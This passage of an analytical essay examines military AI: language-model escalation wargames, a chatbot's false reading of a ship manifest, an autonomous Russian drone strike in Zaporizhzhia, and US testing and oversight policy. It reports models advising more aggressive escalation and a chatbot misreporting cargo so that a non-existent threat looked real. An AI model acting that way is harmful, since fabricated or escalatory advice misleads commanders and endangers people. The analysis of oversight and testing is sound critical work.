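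These results would mean little if people behaved the same way in the same games. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but they differed on particular actions and could be more aggressive. When a model was told to write out a discussion among several advisers, the advisers agreed with one another far too readily. Describing all of them as pacifists, or as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to the outcome. A team of real pacifists would presumably have chosen differently, so these simulated teams are a poor substitute for people who disagree.

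A game can show that a model's advice is unstable or changes with a deadline, but not how often the advice would be bad in a real crisis. The models had only the information the designers gave them about the crisis, and nobody died if they chose badly. Some of their training text about nuclear crises probably came from novels and strategy books, in which escalation makes a better story than a quiet settlement. The models also made the decisions in these games, whereas a real commander could reject their advice. Measuring how a chatbot's advice affects officers' decisions would take an experiment in which some officers face a simulated crisis with its help and others face it without.

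Payne's games also don't test for the kind of error the chatbot made about the ship. The models in the games received true information and had to choose an action. A model that always recommended caution in the games could still have misread the ship's manifest, and commanders who read its report would have been reacting sensibly to a threat that didn't exist.

### Keeping the benefits

One argument for these tools is that intelligence agencies collect far more material than their analysts can read. The defence official who replied to the Daily Beast said the military assesses hundreds of potential threats on any given day. A language model can translate a manifest, search thousands of documents for the three that mention a ship, or detect that two reports contradict each other. Decision-support systems are software that informs or recommends while a person formally decides. *AI for Military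 Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a CSET study of these systems, argues that they can help commanders understand a situation and act sooner.

The same study warns of three kinds of failure: troops may use a system for a job it was not built for, the data may be poor or different from what the developers expected, and people may trust the output too much or too little. It recommends that commanders define what each system is for, train its users, and keep re-evaluating it after it enters service. A rule limiting what the chatbot could be used for could have helped in the case of the ship. For example, it might have let the analyst use the chatbot to find and translate documents, but required a cargo specialist to identify the goods.

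A simpler technical check would require the chatbot to quote the exact line of the manifest behind each claim. Ordinary software could then confirm that the line exists. This would catch an invented crate of centrifuge parts, but not the false conclusion the chatbot drew from a real line about vacuum pumps. Someone who knows about pumps would still have to read the line to catch that error.

Checking every sentence of every report this way would use up much of the time that AI saves. A command could instead decide how much to check based on what the report might lead to. If spending an hour checking the original manifest can prevent an armed boarding of a Chinese ship, it is worth doing before the report circulates, while correcting an error takes only an edit.

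## The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia, 2026

Commanders could call off the boarding of the Chinese ship because they could reach their aircraft by radio. The Russian drones that attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 had no radio link, so nobody could recall them after launch. One of them killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators concluded that onboard software had chosen what to hit.

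### The attack

The New York Times published an investigation of the attack on 24 August, which Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* summarises. Russian operators launched about six small fixed-wing drones towards a petrol station 14 km from the front line. As one approached, its software picked a target, most likely the station's propane tanks. Instead the drone flew into the side of an apartment building, where people had taken cover. The blast killed three of them: Roman Karpii, who was 48, Oleksii Svirin, who was 41, and a student of 19, Tetiana Bubynets.

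In the first official account, reported in Pryamyi's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*, the head of the regional administration said that the drone had hit the petrol station itself, killing two people and injuring nine. The investigators' account differs and is probably more accurate, because they had more time and had examined wreckage.

Ukraine had some warning. On 1 July Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises the defence minister, reported that a Molniya with no control antenna had hit a Ukrainian site. The Molniya is a cheap Russian drone made of plywood, aluminium tubing and foam. This one carried only a camera and a computer, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. Two days later he warned that Russia was using the new version on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia and that drone detectors no longer gave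 protection, according to Channel 24's *Росіяни почали масово застосовувати в Запоріжжі автономні дрони "Молния" з ШІ*. Many detectors work by picking up radio signals, which these drones did not send.

### What the wreckage showed

A missing antenna rules out a pilot, but it doesn't show that software chose the target, because a drone can also fly a preset route to a fixed point, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out. Better evidence came from a small computer, Nvidia's Jetson Orin, which costs a few hundred dollars and is popular with students and robotics developers. Its contents weren't encrypted, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes what investigators found. The computer held images of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera view to stay on course. It also held code that showed which kinds of object the developers had trained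 the drone to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

That code shows what the software could look for, but not what it picked out on 6 July, and no video or log from the flight appears to be public. The investigators inferred from the list of objects and the direction of the attack that the software had chosen the propane tanks.

The accounts also disagree about which drone the readable computer came from. Meduza says it was in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, while The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) refers to computers from other Russian drones. The Times's reporters photographed the modules in two drones that had failed to explode, but the wreckage of the fatal one does not appear in their article. A drone from the same series of attacks very likely ran similar software, though its operators could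 have loaded another version. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the think tank CSIS, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. In Rzeczpospolita's version, she said this would be the case if the findings hold up.

If Russia encrypts the computers in later drones, investigators may find a camera and a computer they cannot read, but no antenna. They would then struggle to tell a drone that picks its own target from one that flies to fixed coordinates.

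### Target, recognition or guidance

There is strong evidence that people chose to attack a petrol station. Operators aimed the drones at one, and developers had trained the software on objects found there. Russia was attacking other petrol stations at the time. Komersant Ukrainian's *Russia attacked five gas stations in the Dnipropetrovsk region overnight* reported attacks on five in that neighbouring region on the night of 1 July. A drone that worked perfectly would have blown up propane tanks at a petrol station in the afternoon, which could easily have killed more than three people.

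There is no direct evidence of a recognition error. The model may have identified the tanks correctly or mistaken something on the apartment building for a tank, and the wreckage would look the same either way. One drone expert told the Times that developers had trained the software in virtual reality. If so, it may have had trouble recognizing real tanks, for the same reasons that other target recognition software failed outside its tests.

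The evidence points more towards guidance in the last seconds. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the station, and Главком's *Російський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом убив трьох цивільних у Запоріжжі* that it caught the wall while manoeuvring. A small aeroplane can't turn sharply. Its turning radius is

$$r=\frac{v^2}{g\tan\phi}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\phi$ is the angle at which it banks. At 25 metres per second and a 45-degree bank, the radius is about 64 metres. If the software first reacts to a wall 30 metres ahead, the drone can move only seven or eight metres sideways before it gets there.

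This part of the software may not have used machine learning. The simplest guidance program keeps the target in the centre of the picture and flies towards it, without accounting for a building at the edge of the route. Such a program would have worked as specified, and the fault would lie with whoever left obstacle avoidance out of the specification. The drone's builders may also have given it too little control or too weak a motor for the manoeuvre.

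A pilot watching the video might have approached from another side or turned away from the people below, but might also have hit the wall. Russia had deliberately removed that safeguard because a drone with no radio link is immune to radio jamming and does not reveal its operator's position.

### Holding a lock and choosing a target

Most AI-guided drones in Ukraine leave the choice of target to a person. For NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), reporters watched a test by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, in a field outside Kyiv. A pilot flew a drone towards a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. The pilot selected the car and let go of the controls after a red flash showed that the software had locked on. The drone then flew itself to the car. The company's software takes over for the last 500 metres.

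To stay locked on a target, software has to find it again in each new frame of video. A basic version compares the image patch around the target with nearby patches in the next frame, picks the closest match and steers towards it. The software doesn't need to identify the object, because the pilot has already done that. It can still switch to the wrong object if the target looks like its surroundings.

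Software that chooses its own target has to search everything in the camera's view and reject whatever isn't a target. If it checks 200 harmless objects and has an independent 1% chance of mistaking each one for a target, the chance of at least one mistake is about 87%. The software doesn't have to make those decisions when a pilot selects a particular tank.

Pilots need the lock because they often lose contact just before impact. Dmytro Zhluktenko, who analyses lessons learned for a Ukrainian drone regiment, attributes this partly to jamming and partly to the drones themselves, according to Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*. Once the pilot loses contact, a locked drone is as hard to stop as the ones over Zaporizhzhia, though a person has looked at its target shortly before. A drone flying at 25 metres per second takes 20 seconds to cover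 500 metres, and in that time a bus could pull up beside an army lorry.

Some drones fall between the two types. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* describes one, the American-made Hornet. The operator selects an object, which the software may already have flagged, and the drone then attacks it. That could let one person oversee several drones. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, said a human always authorises the strike. But an operator who confirms one suggestion after another may examine each less closely than a pilot who has to find the target.

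### Hit rates in Ukraine

Breaking Defense (2025) reports Bondar's finding that Ukraine put nearly 2 million drones on contract in 2024, of which only about 10,000 definitely used AI guidance. In September 2026 a defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets alone in three months, mostly with AI guidance.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since the start of the year. It did not say how many strikes had succeeded or how many drones had missed. If Ukraine also launched ten times as many AI-guided drones, their success rate did not change.

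The usual estimate of the benefit, from CSIS, is that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. Steckler (2026) cites it in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* and adds that the strikes remain imprecise. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs about seven drones to get one to its target without the software, and fewer than one and a half with it. The Fourth Law claims that its guidance module multiplies hit rates by two to five and adds 10% to 20% to the cost of a drone. Even with the smallest improvement and the largest added cost, each hit would cost 40% less, which explains why an army short of money would buy an imperfect product.

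Euromaidan Press, citing *Forbes*, reported that a Ukrainian drone commander called Michael found his tests of lock-on inconclusive because the target had to stand out clearly from the background. He also said that a skilled pilot with good equipment could match the 80% hit rate that developers advertised. The software may therefore help tired or inexperienced pilots more than it helps the best ones.

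The ministry has since run a common test. Each drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Teams had three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven companies passed. A drone with probability $p$ of hitting on each attempt passes with probability

$$p^2(3-2p)$$

so one that hits half the time has an even chance of passing. If all seven drones were equally good, six passes would fit a hit rate of about 76% best, but would also be consistent with anything from about 45% to 96%. The ministry's description mentions no camouflage, decoys or jamming.

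Camouflage matters a great deal at the front. Ihor Matviyuk, the drone company director, estimates that automatic targeting finds less than half of targets. The CSIS figure is about reaching targets, so the two could both be right. Matviyuk told Air Force Times that his company's operators always give the final command, to avoid hitting civilians.

No comparable figures exist for software that chooses its own targets. Beskrestnov said in July that both countries were at an early stage of testing it in combat. According to Meduza, some of the Russian drones exploded and others failed to detonate, but nobody has published how many of them found the right target. Former Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov told the Times that Ukraine had tested similar systems in occupied Crimea against fuel depots and military equipment, and that no civilians had died.

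### American drones

Steckler writes that American systems backed by multimillion-dollar investments also struggled early in the war, and that many Ukrainian fighters criticised them. This is weak evidence about machine learning, because Steckler does not separate software faults from jamming or poor hardware. For example, jamming can block a drone's satellite navigation and send it off course even if its recognition model works well.

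The Hornet communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, and Zhluktenko said that steep dives and sharp manoeuvres sometimes break the connection. The lock-on software compensates for this. Small drones also can't carry powerful computers, which can make their models perform worse. According to Steckler, the best object detectors that run on portable devices perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions.

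Some American firms did much better after they began developing and testing their drones in Ukraine. Companies owned by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, have supplied drones that flew thousands of missions there.

### Learning within days or weeks

The Fourth Law tests its drones every day and trains its models on combat footage. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, a Ukrainian deputy defence minister said that the military received more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month and used AI to analyse them. Pilots can also report a fault to a developer in the same country, sometimes after watching it happen on their screens.

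The enemy adapts just as fast. In 2026 Russian troops began painting zebra stripes on lorries to confuse Ukrainian drones, and photographs soon showed one with black and white swirls instead. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas told RFE/RL that people easily see through such a disguise, but that developers would need thousands of images of it to retrain a model. Keeping a pilot in charge helps developers collect them, because each time a pilot locks on to a striped lorry, the drone records the new disguise on a target that a person has already identified. A drone searching on its own may fly past the same lorry and record nothing useful.

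Retraining a model to recognise more disguises can also make it misclassify more civilian vehicles. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy told RFE/RL that a model trained on military buses should not classify school buses as military too. Ukrainian drones hunt lorries on roads that civilians also use, so a model that misses fewer painted lorries may classify more civilian ones as targets. Steckler describes a similar problem with self-driving cars, which crashed more after training on crash data because their evasive manoeuvres became so violent.

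Some developers withhold automatic features because they have too little experience with them. DevDroid, a Ukrainian company, makes machine guns that detect and track people automatically, but it has left automatic firing switched off because Ukrainian and Russian soldiers may wear the same uniform. It wants more feedback from troops before it decides when the feature is safe.

### Harm that nobody records

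A drone with no link sends back no video for this kind of feedback, so its developers must find out what it did some other way. In one case summarised in Particle News' *Ukrainian Maker Says Fully Autonomous Drones Killed Soldiers in 2024 Test*, the head of Matviyuk's company, Aero Center, said the company had sent out ten quadcopters to find and attack targets without a video link. Later reconnaissance found a couple of dead Russian soldiers and a destroyed lorry. The summary does not say what happened to the rest of the drones.

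Suppose an army sends 100 such drones, of which 50 hit military targets, 40 crash in empty fields and 10 hit houses. Reconnaissance of the target area finds the 50 successes. The army records the other 50 as misses, without distinguishing the 10 that hit houses from the 40 that did no harm. A new version that hits 60 targets and 20 houses would appear to be an improvement.

Lock-on drones have a smaller version of this problem, because the video may cut out before impact. Another drone can film the strike, but it needs its own working link. Fibre-optic drones trail a cable that the enemy can't jam, so the pilot keeps control and video until impact, but the cable limits their range.

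In Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine recovered drone computers that the Russian developers will never get back, so Ukrainian investigators may know more about some of these flights than the developers do. Russia could still learn from Ukrainian news reports that its drone had hit a wall. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, expects the Russians to look for such errors and correct them, which would make the next drone more likely to get round the building and reach the petrol station. Residents have also begun to adapt, hanging plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to make them harder to recognise.

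## Testing and fielding rules in the United States, 2025–2026

Ukrainian drone makers can change their software after a bad week at the front and try it again the next week. The United States has usually bought weapons through a slower, fixed sequence, in which testers judge a finished product before troops depend on it. Machine learning software doesn't fit that sequence well because developers rarely stop changing it. In 2025 and 2026 the Pentagon sped up its adoption of AI and shrank its independent testing office while its engineers were still working out how to test the software.

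### The traditional order

In developmental testing, which comes first, engineers, often working with the contractor, check whether a weapon meets its specifications, such as a missile's range or its seeker's ability to work in the cold. In operational testing, ordinary troops then use the weapon in realistic conditions. A radar that met every specification can still fail at this stage if a tired sergeant can't read the screen.

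Congress created DOT&E in 1983 to oversee operational tests. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the advocacy group POGO, traces the decision to M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and to embarrassing test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. By law, a major weapon programme can't enter full production until operational testing is complete and DOT&E has reported to Congress, and the contractor's staff mostly can't take part in the trials.

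Testers have never been able to try a weapon in every condition, so they use theory to predict how it will perform in the rest. If a shell flies 20 km at 0°C and 21 km at 20°C, physics gives good reason to expect about 20.5 km at 10°C. Machine learning lacks any such theory, according to *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from DTE&A, the Pentagon office for developmental testing. A recognition model that passes in light snow and in heavy snow might still fail in moderate snow.

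DTE&A also considers fixed configurations obsolete and wants testing to continue after troops receive the software. But it has no formally approved policy for this yet and refers testers to its guidebook and emerging guidance.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) accepts that live tests can't cover every combat scenario and proposes more simulation, which testers would have to keep checking against physical trials. The office also wants to reduce or even eliminate the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. This makes sense because faults are cheaper to correct when found early, but contractors' own results would then carry more weight in the judgement of an office that Congress set up to be independent of them.

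### Three thousand clean trials

A simple calculation shows how much testing a low failure rate requires. Suppose a model fails on a fraction $p$ of trials, independently each time. The chance that it gets through $n$ trials without failing is $(1-p)^n$. If that chance is below 5%, a clean run is good evidence that the true failure rate is lower than $p$. The highest rate that testers can't rule out at 95% confidence is therefore given by

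$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\quad\text{so}\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| To show that the failure rate is below | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,740 |

The results of these trials apply only to the conditions that the testers sampled. Testers who wanted to make the same claim separately for each combination of day or night, four kinds of terrain and three kinds of weather would need 24 sets of 3,000 trials, or 72,000 in total. With a shell, they could test a few combinations and interpolate the rest. The trials also have to be independent, and a hundred frames from one video are closer to one trial than to a hundred.

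The result also no longer applies once the model changes. If a new version arrives every 30 days, testers must run 100 trials a day to finish 3,000 before the next one. A computer can run that many in minutes for software that labels stored images, but 100 trials a day is not feasible for aircraft like the X-62A, which flew 21 times in its first series of AI tests.

Simulation can supply a large number of trials, but only of situations its designers included. A million simulated trials without a failure would put the failure rate in the simulation below about 3 in a million. If 1% of real situations are unlike anything in the simulation, and the model fails in a tenth of those, its real failure rate is still 1 in 1,000.

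Plenty of military software doesn't need to be this reliable. A tool that drafts travel forms may be useful even if one draft in ten needs correcting, and 29 good drafts would be enough to support a claim that it does at least that well. The amount of testing should therefore depend on what the software is for, and a single deadline for all software is hard to justify.

### The January strategy

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's new name. It set a target of deploying the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and made the ability to meet that target a primary criterion for buying models. Integration, security approval and any testing have to fit within those 30 days.

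Hegseth also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. He named testing and certification among the areas where he wanted obstacles removed. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department would treat such barriers as "operational risks".

The board can waive only non-statutory requirements, but the testing requirements for some AI software are non-statutory. The law that requires testing before full production applies to major weapon programmes, not to a chatbot licence. The department's 2024 manual on testing AI-enabled systems is policy, so the board could presumably waive it. Congress would have to change the law to remove the equivalent test for a new jet.

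AI researchers paid most attention to the strategy's claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth didn't define alignment, which roughly means whether a system does what its commanders intend. The claim can't be right as a general rule, because both risks depend on what the system is used for. Poor alignment wastes some staff time in a program that summarises maintenance manuals, but could get people killed in one that ranks targets.

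The strategy also makes it hard to find out whether the sentence is true in any given case. Officials must report how fast they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, and they must set benchmarks for "objectivity". The text doesn't require them to report how often the software is wrong. A project that fielded a bad model quickly would score well on speed, and might score well on usage until troops stopped using it.

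The first demonstrations of the strategy's seven priority projects were due by July. The department missed that deadline, according to Kane and Chaudhry, and by mid-August had not commented on the projects' status.

### The June memorandum and the defence act

President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. That is a fair description of the emphasis, but the memorandum also contains a good deal about testing. Assurance is one of its four pillars, along with adoption, adaptation and accountability. The Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence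 had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. The Pentagon had 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons, which it must now review every year. The memorandum also calls for an AI test range, if Congress funds it.

It defines reliability as performing without failure "under given conditions", which testers can measure by running repeated trials in those conditions. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions. Testers cannot show that a model is robust in this sense by running trials only within the intended conditions, however many they run.

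Agencies must also ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If a supplier could change the model behind a chatbot without telling the government, testers would not know that their earlier results no longer applied.

Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum neither names an office responsible for assurance nor directs money to it. They are right about the money but a little harsh about responsibility, because the memorandum specifies who must write the test methods, though not who must run the tests or stop a model that fails them. They also attribute a one-month deadline for new models to the memorandum, but that deadline comes from the January strategy and is not in the memorandum's public text.

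In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress had tried to fill some of these gaps. It authorised a testing sandbox (a closed environment where staff can try out AI safely), a team from several offices to evaluate models, and a governance body to settle who is accountable for overseeing AI. Kane and Chaudhry report that by August 2026 the Pentagon had set up none of the three, though all their deadlines had passed. They also want Congress to fund independent testing centres. These would use classified data to compare models with human analysts at recognising targets, and would repeat the comparison for each new version of a model.

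### Cuts to the testing office

The Pentagon had meanwhile shrunk DOT&E, the office best placed to object. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to drop any work the law didn't require. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he gave officials seven days to issue dismissal notices to civilian staff who were not being kept, and put the office's senior executives on leave immediately.

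Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that, by GAO's count, DOT&E went from 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. This is a deeper cut than the halving that news reports often describe. The number had risen to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

The number of programmes DOT&E oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some had finished testing, and the services had cancelled or merged others, but DOT&E also decided that some no longer needed its oversight. The number of programmes per authorised civilian post still rose, from about two to nearly four in January 2026. This is a rough measure of workload, since not every post belongs to an action officer, who assesses individual programmes.

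Action officers told GAO that they had received more programmes than before, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They thought this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. A halt to a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Military Times (2026) reports that one of the two directorates the office abolished had covered emerging technologies, and that the office lost expertise in electronic warfare.

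DOT&E's deputy directors had been senior executives, roughly equal in standing to two-star generals, but their replacements are more junior. A letter from Senator Warren's office (August 2026) quotes GAO's finding that the senior executives had put DOT&E "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programmes. A junior official may find it harder to tell a general that a favourite programme isn't ready.

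Hegseth expected the cut to save $300 million a year. His spokesman told reporters that it removed duplication and returned DOT&E to the role set by law, according to DefenseScoop. The argument has some merit, because the Army, Navy and Air Force run the trials themselves, while DOT&E oversees and reports on them. Operational testing continued after the office shrank. GAO described a risk but didn't identify any faulty weapon that had reached troops as a result of the cut. Independent oversight also doesn't guarantee that problems get fixed. Before 2003, testers had apparently found that Patriot had trouble identifying missiles, and the Army didn't fix it.

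DOT&E's oversight is weakest for the Pentagon's fastest-moving programmes. The middle tier of acquisition lets programmes skip many of the usual steps. In February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand that work. Action officers told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid tests that the law requires of major programmes.

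### The Navy's drone boats

In the spring and summer of 2025 the US Navy tested small uncrewed boats off California. The boats were part of Replicator, a programme that was supposed to deliver thousands of drones by August 2025.

Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces the Wall Street Journal's account of a launch of about 30 boats in May. Boats running Anduril's Lattice software rejected their instructions and shut down to idle, and crews towed them ashore until nine the next morning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that the company had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and checked the software's configuration.

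On 23 June a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor when the vessel's engine started. The vessel sped past the support boat, capsized it and threw the captain into the water. The Navy blamed an "inadvertent command" but would not say whether it came from a person or a malfunction, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*.

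According to Katrina Manson's history of Project Maven, in a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026), an operator on the dock had accidentally disabled the lock that kept the drone boat out of its autonomous mode. In that mode the software, made by L3Harris, had to keep the boat 80 metres from every other object, which was impossible while it was being towed. The drone pulled away, swerved from side to side and then headed back towards the overturned boat. Its captain had no control that could stop the drone. Another captain steered between the man in the water and the drone, and a third pulled him out, all within three minutes. He was not seriously hurt.

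In July one boat stalled during another test. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second boat hit it from the side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision. A person with direct knowledge told the agency that software failures combined with human error caused both the June and July accidents. The person said the problems included poor communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software added to them. The Pentagon then paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million.

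There is no public evidence that learned software caused any of the three incidents. The 80-metre distance sounds like a rule that a programmer wrote, and the boat seems to have followed it in June when it should never have applied. The cause of the collision is less clear. GAO's *Navy's Robotic Autonomous Systems* notes that the Navy's uncrewed systems depend partly on machine learning, and a learned model might have failed to recognise a stationary boat ahead. But Reuters' source gave a different explanation, and the Navy has not released the logs that could settle the question.

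The usual remedies worked after the June accident, as they did after the YFQ-42A crash. The Navy stopped the exercise, investigators found the cause, and engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently.

The incidents also bear on Hegseth's aim, in the January strategy, of replacing components as fast as the commercial market does. The Navy was already combining one company's boats with another's software. Two types of boat and three suppliers of software make six combinations, and each can fail where the parts exchange messages, even if every part passed its own tests. If all three suppliers update their software monthly, testers face six new combinations a month.

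### What counts as a useful failure

The makers reply that tests exist to find faults. "We do fail … a lot", Anduril wrote after the November reports, in a statement summarised in Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The company said that its engineers run thousands of tests a year, that large exercises combining different companies' products are the right place to find such problems, and that it had corrected the fault in the boats before testing resumed. A spokesperson said in Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* that failures in testing are "a natural – and intentional – part" of improvement.

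This is a good answer to the claim that a crash on a test range proves a product is bad, since a manufacturer whose tests never fail is probably not testing hard enough. But it doesn't address the four sailors' complaint, which was about danger to people during the test. The X-62A flights had a safety pilot and a proven backup system for the AI, while the captain in the harbour had no way to switch the drone off.

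Outsiders also need to know how many tests went well. Reuters reported that two of Anduril's Altius drones had crashed in Air Force tests in one month, but couldn't establish how many Altius flights had failed in total. The company said the drone had flown more than 2,000 hours, but didn't give the results of those flights. Two crashes in 20 flights would be alarming, but two in 2,000 would imply, with 95% confidence, a crash rate below about 1 in 300, which might be acceptable for a drone meant to be used once.

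### The argument for speed

If an army keeps using an old model while it tests a better one, it accepts the old model's mistakes for longer, and test reports leave out that harm. Hegseth made the general point in a November 2025 speech, saying the Pentagon meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", according to Military Times.

Suppose a translation model gets 4% of sentences wrong. A new one will probably get 2% wrong, but there is a 10% chance of an unexpected weakness that would raise its error rate to 8%. On average the new model would be wrong on

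$$0.9\times2\%+0.1\times8\%=2.6\%$$

of sentences. Fielding it untested is better than spending a year on tests with the old one. And the benefit is larger if models are improving quickly, as they have been.

Combat also gives developers data that tests under familiar conditions can't. Anduril says that early in the war in Ukraine, jamming left many drones with hit rates of only 10% to 15%, and that its own Altius and Ghost drones struggled too. No American test range had prepared the company for Russian jamming. It sent engineers to work beside Ukrainian units and redesigned Ghost based on the units' feedback.

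Some of the delay comes from security checks that don't test whether software works. Before a program can run on a government network, officials must certify that it won't make the network less secure, which can take 12 to 18 months. In a mid-2026 survey cited by Kane and Chaudhry, none of the Pentagon decision-makers reported a time under six months. Kane and Chaudhry consider much of the barrier removal overdue, and want provisional security approval to become the default for AI models that change quickly. But they would keep a separate test of whether a model does its job, and wouldn't let a targeting cell use a model without that test.

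I find this separation persuasive, and the translation example suggests why. A test on 300 sentences would produce about 6 errors from the good version of the new model and about 24 from the bad one, which is easily enough to tell them apart. An army that fielded the new model only if it had the good version, and otherwise kept the old model, would average 2.2% errors. The test might take a day. Testing therefore causes little delay when the errors are common and a computer can score the work.

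The case for fielding a system quickly is much weaker when its failures are rare and very harmful. A test of 300 examples would probably miss a fault that appears once in 5,000 targets, and field experience would reveal it only after someone had attacked the wrong target.

Better testing can also be faster. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) compared Pentagon policies with the practices of companies that bring complicated products to market quickly. Those companies involve testers early, test in repeated cycles and collect users' comments throughout. The Pentagon's policies for its largest categories of weapon programme mostly didn't require these practices. GAO made 13 recommendations. All were still open in March 2026, with some revisions not due until January 2028. The Navy rejected a recommendation to require a process for collecting users' feedback throughout testing, and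 offered instead to recommend that managers invite fleet representatives to planning groups.

### Britain and China

Britain puts more of the burden on the people who want to field the software. In November 2024 its Ministry of Defence issued a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, which covers a system from the first plans to its retirement. Defence organisations must appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and teams must assess a project's ethical risks and refer the serious ones upwards. The directive builds on the British practice of requiring a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Someone who wants to move a recognition model from desert to snow would have to explain why the old evidence still applies.

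A safety case can combine trials, simulations, limits on use and backup systems, so it suits software that nobody can test exhaustively, but it can also become a paperwork exercise. In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the hazard that probably caused the fire. Many of the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. Learned software won't have a record that long, but even a few months without a visible failure could lead people to assume it is safe.

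The American strategy assumes a race, mainly with China, so it matters what Chinese officers think of their own software. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles by defence experts for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). Many of these experts doubted that the technology was ready. They worried about a shortage of good military data, weak testing and standards, and systems that an enemy could deceive or hack. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its developers have far less combat data than American developers.

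These articles are several years old, and Chinese AI has improved a great deal since. Writers in military journals don't decide what the armed forces buy, and some may exaggerate a problem to win money for solving it. Still, if both countries struggle to make the software dependable, a few weeks of testing probably harms the United States less than the strategy implies. An American commander also gains little from fielding a model before China does if the model fails in the first week of a war.

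## What the cases share, and why earlier experience transfers poorly

Troops using a system discover the failures that testers missed, and the military then has to learn from them. The table compares how failures were discovered in the cases so far.

| Case | What failed | Model error? | What should have caught it | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | Identification of friendly aircraft | No, hand-written rules | Operational testing, then the crews | Testers beforehand, apparently; investigators after three deaths |
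| Air Force recognition test | Labels on images from a new angle | Yes | Testing | Testers |
| DARPA's people detector | Detection of Marines in disguise | Yes | Testing | The Marines and the developers |
| AI-flown F-16 | Nothing serious, on public evidence | None reported | Safety pilot and automatic limits | Not applicable |
| Lavender | Identification of some people as militants | Probably, along with bad data | Analysts' review | Officers who checked a sample |
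| Navy drone boats, 2025 | An accidental command, and software faults | No public sign of one | Mode lock, or a way to stop the boat | Crews on the water |
| Minab, 2026 | An outdated database entry | No public sign of one | Review of the target | One analyst in 2019; others after the strike |
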